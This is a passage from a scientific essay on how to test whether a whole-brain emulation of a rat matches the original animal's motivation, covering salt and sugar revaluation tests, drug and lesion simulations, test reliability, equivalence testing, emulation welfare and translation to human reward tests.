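Later models come closer to matching animals' behavior. *Reward Bases* stores a separate learned value for each type of reward and weights these values by the animal's current state. In a simple case, the salt lever has a salt value of 1, and the weight on salt is −1 in a healthy rat and +1 in a depleted one. Changing the weight reverses the lever's value at once, with no search through possible futures. An emulation that passes the salt test therefore remembers which kind of reward the lever predicts, but it may not plan ahead.

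It is still unclear why rats can revalue a salt lever without tasting salt but must taste sugar solution while thirsty before they work harder for it. One proposal, which Dayan and Berridge attribute to Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, is that the planning system's estimate of the new value is too uncertain to override an old habit until a taste reduces the uncertainty. Steven Byrnes, in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, suggests that inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem treat salt as good when the animal is depleted, but receive only predictions about the next few seconds. Salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas a rat that pressed for sugar solution still had to walk to the dish. If Byrnes is right, adding a few seconds' delay to the simulation could make a good emulation fail the test.

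### Simulated drugs and lesions

Changing the brain's chemistry can test the circuit that links a cue to its value. As with the interface, experimenters should base the simulated dose on something other than the emulation's behaviour, such as the share of receptors that the real drug blocks.

Zhang and colleagues report a test of the wanting account's prediction about raised dopamine. Two familiar cues were given in a row, followed by sugar. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine, increased the ventral pallidum's response mainly to the second cue, the one closest to the sugar, and much less to the first cue or the sugar. An emulation would fail this test if raising dopamine strengthened its response to all three.

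Dopamine release should also change with the animal's state. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) found that a meal quickly reduced how much dopamine a food cue released in rats' nucleus accumbens, without any new pairings of the cue with food.

The effect of blocking dopamine on salt appetite is less clear. On the wanting account, the salt lever should lose some of its new attraction. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens didn't change salt appetite, though it did affect how much water the animals drank. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* cites an experiment in which silencing the pathway from the midbrain's dopamine region to the accumbens reduced salt intake. Drinking salt and approaching a cue for it are different behaviours, so both results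 could be right. Until someone repeats the lever test with dopamine blocked, neither outcome should count against an emulation.

According to Dayan and Berridge, rats without a neocortex can still revalue what they have learned about salt the first time they need salt. An emulation should therefore still pass at least some forms of the salt test after its simulated cortex is removed, and it could also pass with a badly modelled cortex. The lever tests with food are more likely to expose that fault, since *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* links part of the cortex to incentive learning in mice.

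### Reading the pattern

A low score on one test has many possible causes, but they should produce different patterns across several tests. The table gives predictions for an emulation of a rat that was trained before its brain was scanned. It assumes a dopamine loss too mild to slow simple movements, opioid stimulation at one of the small forebrain sites where it increases liking, slow limbs with normal facial movements, and a tongue that barely detects taste.

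| Measure | Dopamine loss | Opioid stimulation | Motor fault | Taste fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to make one simple movement | Same | Same | Longer | Same |
| Presses for sugar | Fewer | More | Fewer | Fewer once sugar arrives |
| Preference for sugar over chow when both are free | Same | Same or stronger | Same | Weaker |
| Positive facial reactions to sugar | Same | More | Same | Fewer |
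| Approach to a familiar sugar cue | Weaker | Stronger | Slower, same target | Same at first |
| Shift between levers after a meal of one food | Same, with fewer presses | Uncertain | Same, with fewer presses | Little or none |
| First approach to a salt cue when depleted | Uncertain | Uncertain | Normal, but slower | Normal |

The dopamine column draws on the experiments with effort and taste reactions described earlier, and on evidence cited by Dayan and Berridge that incentive learning still occurs when dopamine receptors are blocked. The predictions for motor and taste faults come mostly from reasoning. For example, a weakened sense of taste shouldn't affect the first approach to the salt lever, because the rat tastes nothing during that test.

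Suppose three emulations of the same rat each press a lever for sugar half as often as the rat did. The scores below are invented and are given as percentages of the rat's own scores.

| | Emulation A | Emulation B | Emulation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses for sugar | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Speed of a simple movement | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Positive facial reactions to sugar | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Share of trials with an approach to the sugar cue | 45 | 100 | 95 |

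Emulation A moves normally and reacts normally to sugar, but the cue barely attracts it, so its dopamine system is the first place to look. Emulation B goes to the cue every time but at half speed, which suggests a fault in its limbs. Emulation C still approaches the cue it learned about before the scan, but reacts weakly to the sugar itself. That fits a taste fault, although a fault in the liking circuits could look the same. A devaluation test would help distinguish the two, because an emulation that can tell the two foods apart should still switch levers when one food is devalued.

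Faults can also cancel out. An emulation with too little dopamine and too much opioid activity might press a lever exactly as often as the rat, but its facial reactions to sugar would be too strong. A researcher who counted only presses would mistake it for a good copy.

The table covers each fault on its own, but a real emulation may have several at once. A severe loss of dopamine also slows movement, so it would produce most of the results in the motor column. The table leaves out missing hunger signals because they show up mainly when hungry and fed sessions are compared.

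### What the body has to tell the brain

These tests work only if the emulation can be hungry, full or short of salt. In a living rat, a lack of salt raises blood levels of two hormones, aldosterone and angiotensin II. Aldosterone acts on neurons in the amygdala, in a nearby forebrain region and in the brainstem. Angiotensin II acts on other neurons, including some that respond to thirst. Ghrelin, a hormone that increases appetite, and stress chemicals both affect dopamine neurons directly. The emulation must also receive signals from the stomach and gut separately from taste, since a rat can taste food that never reaches its stomach.

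The simulated neurons also need the right receptors, and the hormones have to change how those neurons respond to their other inputs, not just add activity. Robinson and Berridge examined the brains of 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active. The need for salt and the sight of the lever together strongly raised Fos in the midbrain's dopamine region, but the need alone did not reliably raise it there. An emulation in which salt depletion excited the dopamine neurons all day would have the wrong mechanism, even if it ran to the lever.

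### When the modeller writes the hunger signal

No current emulation has a body that gets hungry by itself, so modellers will probably add the hunger signal by hand. Where in the emulation they add it determines what they can conclude from a passed test.

At one extreme, the program could set κ by hand, with a line that makes the salt lever attractive whenever a switch marked "depleted" is on. The emulation's approach would then show only that it can see the lever and walk to it. If the program instead made every salty taste pleasant when the switch is on, the emulation would still have to connect the lever with the coming taste. A pass would then be evidence that it had stored the right kind of memory, but the programmer would still have set the value of salt.

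A much better method is to activate only the neurons that detect the hormones, at rates recorded in salt-depleted rats, and leave everything after them to the emulated brain. If the salt lever then becomes attractive and the other levers don't change, the brain model has combined a bodily need with a memory to produce a value that nobody programmed in. The rats got their salt appetite from injections, so starting the signal artificially in the emulation is still a fair comparison. This method doesn't test the body's part, such as whether salt need would begin after the right amount of sweating or end after the right amount of salt.

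The modeller should choose the salt-need signal before seeing how the emulation behaves, and should also try a hunger signal, which should make the sugar lever more attractive and leave the salt lever repulsive. If any strong input to the hypothalamus sends the emulation to the salt lever, the salt-need signal is probably just making it more active, or making it approach whatever it used to avoid. The modeller can also run the test on copies with shuffled connections between the hormone-sensing neurons and the reward circuits. If those copies also go to the salt lever, the emulation's pass is weak evidence about the real wiring.

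## Deciding whether the copy matches the animal, and what that says about humans

An emulated rat will never get exactly the same scores as its original, because the original would not get the same scores twice either. To judge whether a difference matters, researchers need to know how much one rat's scores vary from day to day and how much scores differ between rats.

### Species, strain and individual

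An emulation that works for sugar, and works harder when hungry, behaves like a rat. If it also works about as hard as the average rat of its strain, it is a good model of the strain. But to show that the scan preserved one animal's motivational profile, researchers have to show that the emulation reproduces how that animal differed from others of its strain. Linssen and Koene allow fidelity to mean likeness to the original individual or to "stereotyped brains", so anyone who publishes a fidelity score has to state which comparison they made.

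Matching a strain is easier. MacKay and Anholt (2007) review evidence that behavioural differences between mouse strains reappear in different laboratories and over decades.

Matching an individual is harder, because an individual can be far from the average. *Altered gating of Kv1.4 in the nucleus accumbens suppresses motivation for reward* reports breakpoints for sucrose in 111 rats. The top quarter averaged 270 presses for a single reward and the bottom quarter averaged 57. An emulation with a breakpoint near the middle would be a bad copy of a rat from either quarter.

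Animals with nearly identical genes differ too. *Lifetime development of behavioural phenotype in the house mouse (Mus musculus)* describes 40 inbred mice that lived under the same strictly controlled conditions. The distances they walked in an open arena at 85 and 120 days of age correlated at about 0.36, so some of their differences lasted.

Researchers could test whether emulations resemble their individual originals by scanning five rats of one strain and asking someone to match each emulation to its rat from the test scores alone. A person who guessed would get all five pairs right one time in 120. If the emulations had captured only the traits shared by the strain, the matches would be no better than guesses.

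### How repeatable the scores are

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between animals:

reliability = variance of the animals' lasting levels / variance of their scores

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between animals. The rest comes from whatever changes between sessions, such as how well an animal slept. If the same animals take the test twice, the correlation between their two sets of scores estimates the test's reliability.

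For sucrose preference, the evidence is discouraging. *Stable long-term individual differences in 50-kHz vocalization rate and call subtype prevalence* reports six pairs of tests in 24 rats, with the bottles' positions balanced within each pair. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability of the average of all six pairs, was 0.61. If the pairs were equally reliable, each one alone had a reliability of

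0.61 / (6 − 5 × 0.61) ≈ 0.21

The sucrose test may work less well in mice. *Update in the methodology of the chronic stress paradigm* concludes that it can typically reveal differences between groups of mice but not between individual mice.

Place preference seems somewhat steadier. In *Distinct behavioral phenotypes in ethanol-induced place preference*, mice's preference for a place paired with alcohol correlated at 0.42 and 0.39 with their preference in two later tests. The experimenters had given the mice alcohol again before one of these tests, so a simple repeat might have given higher correlations. *Identification of stable individual variation in learning of drug-associated cues in mice* reports a strong correlation between tests one to three days apart for amphetamine and another stimulant.

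Retest correlations for rodents' breakpoints are hard to find. The 111 rats had to keep their lever presses within 10% for three days before the team sorted them into groups. That suggests good short-term reliability, but it leaves out the unsteady days before a rat settled. *Improving preclinical to clinical translation of cognitive function for aging-related disorders* gives three-session averages for marmosets working on a touchscreen. The averages ranged from about 1 response to 118, and the highest scorer's sessions had a standard deviation of 32. The monkeys therefore differed widely, but a single session's score could be far from a monkey's average.

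Retest correlations for the sign-tracking index are also hard to find. Meyer and colleagues found that the behaviour of sign-trackers and goal-trackers grew further apart over five days of training. But a clear split between the types doesn't measure retest reliability, because two rats can swap ranks within the same category.

### The best score a perfect copy can get

Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.6 and researchers make perfect copies of many rats. If each rat and each copy takes the test once, their scores will correlate at only about 0.6, because testing a perfect copy is like testing the rat again. Averaging each copy's score over many runs removes the copy's noise but leaves the original's. In general,

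highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the rat's score × reliability of the copy's score)

With many runs, the copy's reliability approaches 1 and the ceiling rises to √0.6, or about 0.77. To go higher, researchers have to test the living rat more often. Averaging k sessions raises a reliability of r to kr / [1 + (k − 1)r], which gives these ceilings:

| Sessions averaged for the rat | Copy tested once | Copy averaged over 10 runs | Copy averaged over very many runs |
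|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

If each copy took the test many times, a correlation of 0.7 between the rats' scores and their copies' scores would be close to the highest possible if each rat had taken the test once, but would suggest a fault in the copies if each rat had taken it ten times. One pair of sucrose tests had a reliability of 0.21, so even perfect copies averaged over many runs would reach a correlation of only about 0.46.

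The table assumes that a copy's results vary as much from run to run as a rat's do from day to day. But runs that all start from one saved state share whatever tiredness or hunger the rat had when it died. Averaging them removes the chance variation within a session but keeps the effects of that day. The emulation would have to live through several simulated days between tests to average those out too.

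Correlation also misses any error that all the copies share. If every emulation pressed the lever exactly half as often as its original, the correlation could still be perfect.

### The laboratory's share of the score

The surroundings can produce shared errors of this kind. In *Genetics of mouse behavior* (1999), John Crabbe and colleagues tested several inbred strains and one mutant on six behaviours in three laboratories at the same time. They used the same apparatus and protocols in each laboratory and matched many features of the environment. Behaviour still differed markedly between laboratories as well as between strains, and for some tests the size of the genetic difference depended on the laboratory.

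For *Laboratory conditions matter* (2026), Mallien, Munk and colleagues sent littermates from one breeder to four laboratories, which housed them alone or in groups of four. The laboratories harmonised their handling, testing times, equipment and protocols, but their results still differed. At one site, males that lived alone walked less in an open arena than males that lived in groups, while at another they tended to walk more. Only one site found wounds on its males. The team measured stress hormones, nest building and anxiety, among other things, but no responses to reward, so the size of the effect on a breakpoint is unknown.

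Automated cages may help, because they let mice take tests where they live, with less handling. *General Instructions for Using the IntelliCage with Mice* cites work that found consistent strain differences in learning across laboratories using one such system.

A simulated test chamber is effectively another laboratory, with no handlers, neighbouring animals or background smells unless someone programs them. If emulations of ten rats all press the lever less than their originals by the same proportion, the cause is more likely to be the simulated chamber, or an assumption shared by all ten models, than ten separate scanning errors.

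### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Scientists often compare two sets of scores and report no significant difference. A small or noisy experiment will usually miss even a large difference, so an emulation could "pass" because its makers tested it too little.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that the copy matches the animal. Before testing, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would accept as unimportant. Afterwards they calculate a range of plausible values for the true difference, usually a 90% confidence interval. They declare a match only if the whole range lies inside the margin.

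In this invented example, the scores of a rat and its emulation each vary from session to session with a standard deviation of 30 presses, and the margin is 20 presses either way.

| Sessions each | Rat's average minus emulation's | 90% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | −11 to 71 | No | Not shown |
| 40 | 5 | −6 to 16 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 10 | 3 to 17 | Yes | Yes |

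With four sessions, the ordinary test finds no difference, even though the true difference could be as large as 71 presses. With 100 sessions, the difference is real but too small to matter by the chosen standard.

Researchers need to justify the margin, because the verdict depends on it. It should be well below the usual difference between two rats of the same strain, or a copy of the wrong rat could pass. Researchers also need to choose the scoring formula in advance. Yates (2023) notes in *Quantifying conditioned place preference* that the common ways of scoring that test usually agree but sometimes lead to different interpretations.

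If researchers require a match on every test in a large battery, they may reject even a perfect copy. A copy with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only about a 35% chance of passing all ten. Researchers can run more sessions to raise the chance of passing each test, or decide beforehand how many failures to allow.

### Do the tests of wanting agree?

Matching scores are useful only if the tests measure motivation. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix as a way to check whether tests measure what they are meant to measure. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulate the correlations between all the measures. Two measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ, which is called convergent validity. They should also agree more closely with each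 other than with measures of a different trait, which is called discriminant validity.

The correlations in this table are invented, for tests of wanting and speed in living rats.

| Pair of measures | If the tests measure wanting | If they mostly measure movement |
|---|---|---|
| Breakpoint and willingness to climb a barrier | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Breakpoint and speed of single lever presses | 0.2 | 0.6 |
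| Breakpoint and running speed | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In real animals, scores on motivation tests are fairly independent of movement. *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* (King, Tripi and colleagues, 2021) studied 2,716 rats in two groups and found no meaningful relationship between the sign-tracking index and the movement cocaine caused. In *Cocaine locomotor activation, sensitization and place preference in six inbred strains*, mice's place preference for cocaine had correlations between −0.09 and 0.21 with four measures of movement, none of them significant. This doesn't show that the correlations are zero. With so few mice, the true correlation with movement on the test day, estimated at 0.21, could plausibly be above 0.4.

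Measures of wanting agree less consistently. King and colleagues let rats poke their noses into a hole to make the food lever appear. Among the 1,528 rats tested in Buffalo, the sign-tracking index accounted for 38% of the variation in lever presses per appearance in males and 48% in females. But the index also counts contacts with that lever, so the two measures share a method. The index was much more weakly related to the number of nose pokes.

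The same rats learned that one type of floor came with cocaine. King and colleagues expected the sign-trackers to prefer that floor more strongly, as in an earlier experiment with another stock of rats, but found no correlation between the index and the preference. Noise alone can't easily explain this. Suppose the two traits truly correlated at 0.5, and the tests had reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. The observed correlation would be

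0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.28

which would be obvious in more than 1,500 animals. Attraction to a food cue and attraction to a drug-paired place therefore seem to be largely separate traits in this stock of rats.

Measures often agree more strongly when they share a method. *Large-scale characterization of cocaine addiction-like behaviors* found high correlations between rats' breakpoints for cocaine, the growth of their intake, and their pressing despite electric shocks, all of which depend on pressing a lever for the drug. Even measures that share a method can correlate weakly. In *Dissociation of intake and incentive sensitization during intermittent- and continuous-access heroin self-administration*, two measures of how rats took heroin correlated at only 0.30 and 0.37 with tests of their motivation for it.

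Tests can also rank rewards differently. The 29 rats in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* had breakpoints twice as high for cocaine as for sweetened water, yet the paper ranks cocaine low among rats' rewards, based on direct choices between them. Two tests can also correlate highly and still lead to different conclusions. In *The Lateral Preoptic Area and Its Projection to the VTA*, rats pressed a lever for brain stimulation but avoided the place where they received it. The two tests correlated at 0.91 because the rats that took the most stimulation in one also took the most in the other.

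Researchers therefore can't replace a battery of tests with the most convenient one. The weak correlations are still consistent with the predicted patterns for dopamine loss and other faults, because a large fault can shift several measures that normally vary separately.

If researchers had emulations of many rats, they could compare the correlations between tests as well as the scores. In living rats, the cocaine-floor preference and the sign-tracking index are barely correlated. If they correlated at 0.9 across the emulations, the cause would probably be a single setting that differs between emulations, such as overall synaptic strength.

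### A thousand runs of one rat

Researchers can run an emulation through the same test a thousand times overnight. This gives a very precise average for that emulation but no new information about whether the scanning method works on other rats. For that question, 200 runs of each of five emulations count as a sample of five, not 1,000.

Asis followed this rule with the five runs of the fly model that learned to avoid an odour, reporting averages and spreads but not the significance tests that would be appropriate for five separate flies.

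The original animal can't be tested after the scan, so researchers have to decide beforehand which tests to run and how many sessions to give each. More sessions allow a more precise comparison, but they also train the animal, and the emulation inherits that training. Researchers should withhold some of the animal's scores from the emulation's builders until it is finished. Otherwise the builders could adjust it until it matched, and nobody could tell whether the match came from a faithful scan or from the adjustments.

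### When the map varies as much as the animals

An emulation can also differ from its original because the software misread the images of the original's brain. *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) measured how large such errors can be in the circuit of roughly 400 neurons that tracks which way a fly is facing. The study used maps of this circuit from four flies, plus five alternative versions in which the fly stayed the same but one step of the reconstruction changed.

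Their main measure of distance runs from 0, for identical wiring patterns, to 1. Different flies were 0.108 to 0.212 apart. Changing only the software that detects synapses moved a single fly's map by 0.084 to 0.090, about 80% of the distance between the two most similar flies. Versions of another fly's map from an early and a later round of human corrections differed by 0.104, though by much less on some other measures. The distances between flies also include reconstruction differences, because different groups made most of the maps with different methods.

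Yad and Nabila then trained networks with each fly's wiring to remember a direction, which they did with errors under two degrees. Making every connection 1% stronger or weaker raised the errors to between 10 and 28 degrees. Moving a network's settings to another fly's wiring left it performing at about chance. The team then retrained a sturdier set of networks and let about 30 settings readjust after each move. This repaired most of the damage from filtering the same fly's connections differently, but much less of the damage from switching to a new synapse detector or another fly's wiring.

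This fragility comes partly from the training, which pushed the networks towards a finely balanced solution, and real flies tolerate small changes. The synapse-detector result also comes from one fly and older software, and the circuit is not involved in reward. But nobody has shown that reward circuits are easier to reconstruct.

Researchers could check for the problem by building two emulations of each animal from the same images with different software. If a rat's two emulations differ in breakpoint as much as emulations of different rats do, a match with the original could be luck. The correlation between the paired emulations would measure the reliability of the scanning method, which would limit the results as the reliability of a behavioural test does.

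### Whether an emulated rat can suffer

Many of these tests involve hunger, salt depletion, nausea or shock, and nobody knows whether an emulated mouse can feel pain. In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the 2008 roadmap, argues that researchers should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If they treat it like a mouse and it can't feel pain, they lose some time and convenience, but they may cause a great deal of suffering if they treat it as a mere program and it can.

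One objection to these precautions is that feelings may depend on living tissue, in which case the precautions would protect nothing. Another is that they could delay research that might eventually spare living animals. Sandberg's argument doesn't depend on settling the first objection, because it is about how to act under uncertainty. The delay is a real drawback, especially for simple models, because a fly model with no internal state gives much less reason for concern than a rat emulation that eats more when starved and learns to avoid whatever made it ill. If an emulation passed the deprivation tests, there would be more reason to limit their use.

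Sandberg points out that emulations might receive better pain relief than living animals, since a program can silence the relevant neurons without side effects. Silencing them would ruin a test of whether a hungry rat will endure an electric shock to reach food, but not a sucrose test given after surgery on the simulated brain.

The test's limited reliability is another reason to run fewer copies. If the living rat took a test once, and the test's reliability is 0.6, averaging ten runs of a perfect copy instead of using one raises the expected correlation between rat and copy from 0.60 to 0.75. Thousands more runs raise it only to 0.77, and starving thousands of copies to gain 0.02 would be hard to justify under Sandberg's rule.

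### Giving people the animals' tests

Psychologists have adapted several rodent tests for people. In *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation*, Slaney, Perkins and colleagues (2023) gave three of these tests to volunteers with no reported mental illness who had scored high or low on a questionnaire about loss of pleasure.

In the effort-choice task, participants chose between pressing a button 30 times in seven seconds for 50 pence and pressing it 98 times in 21 seconds, with the little finger of their weaker hand, for up to £2. Another task measured how hard they pushed a joystick to catch a moving dot, as a share of their maximum force. This scaling keeps physical weakness from being mistaken for low motivation, and an emulation with a simulated body would need the same correction. In the last task, they sipped sugar solutions and reported whether they could detect any sugar.

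People with more loss of pleasure chose the hard option on 29% of trials, compared with 36% for the others, though the evidence for this difference was weaker without one unusual participant. They also needed stronger sugar to detect it, but pushed the joystick just as hard as the others. Across about 100 people, choosing the hard task correlated at only 0.21 with how much more force they used for larger rewards, and at −0.02 with the weakest sugar they could detect. Human tests of wanting therefore agree only weakly with each other too, and seem largely unrelated to tests of taste.

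### Where rodent results have carried over

Effort-choice tests have the best record of carrying over to humans. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* cites studies in which people with a greater loss of pleasure chose the harder, better-paid option less often. As in rats, dopamine in the striatum appears to affect how strongly effort deters people.

Progressive-ratio tests have given mixed results in studies of depression. Slaney and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with depression gave up earlier than healthy people. But two common ways of modelling depression in rodents, chronic mild stress and early separation from the mother, did not change how hard the animals worked for sugar. The problem may be with those models of depression rather than with the test.

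The sucrose preference test has transferred poorly from rats to humans. Stress often lowers the preference in rats, but *Rat models of reward deficits in psychiatric disorders* notes that depressed patients show no deficit on a similar sweet-taste test. Some studies have found that patients detect sugar less well, but they rate it just as pleasant as other people do. A low score could therefore reflect weaker taste detection in one species and a change in learning or liking in another.

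Place preference occurs in people. Adults came to like a room where they had taken amphetamine, and *Conditioned place preference successfully established in typically developing children* reports the effect in children who had played with an engaging toy on one side of an arena.

Researchers test people for sign-tracking by measuring where they look. In 2020 Daniel Schad and colleagues studied 129 men and compared those who looked at a cue for money with those who looked at the place where the money would appear. Brain scans showed a reward prediction error in the first group but did not detect one in the second, much like the dopamine difference between the two types of rat. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* applies the same distinction to people's food choices. Looking at a cue takes almost no effort, however, so gaze is weaker evidence of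 wanting than a rat's repeated trips to a lever that earns it no extra food.

### Human motives without an animal test

A rat emulation that passed every test would support the methods used to make it, suggesting that the scan had captured learned values, that the receptors were about right and that the body supplied usable signals of need. A human emulation would rely on the same methods and on similar midbrain dopamine neurons, so a failure in rats would be a strong warning. Success in rats would be weaker evidence that a human emulation would work, because much of what people want depends on language, plans for the distant future and other people's opinions.

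Markov observes that depression has two main symptoms, depressed mood and loss of pleasure, and that only loss of pleasure seems possible to assess in animals. Lever tests also don't measure whether someone will keep a promise to a friend who has died, or wants to stop wanting cigarettes. An emulation could have a normal appetite for sugar and money but no longer care about its children.

Unlike a rat, an emulated person could answer questions about such things, but a program trained on the person's diary might give the same answers. Researchers would learn more from choices that require the emulation to give something up, such as whether it spends a free evening helping a friend move house, as the original often did. They would need a record of such choices from before the scan, and most people make too few of them to give a reliable score.
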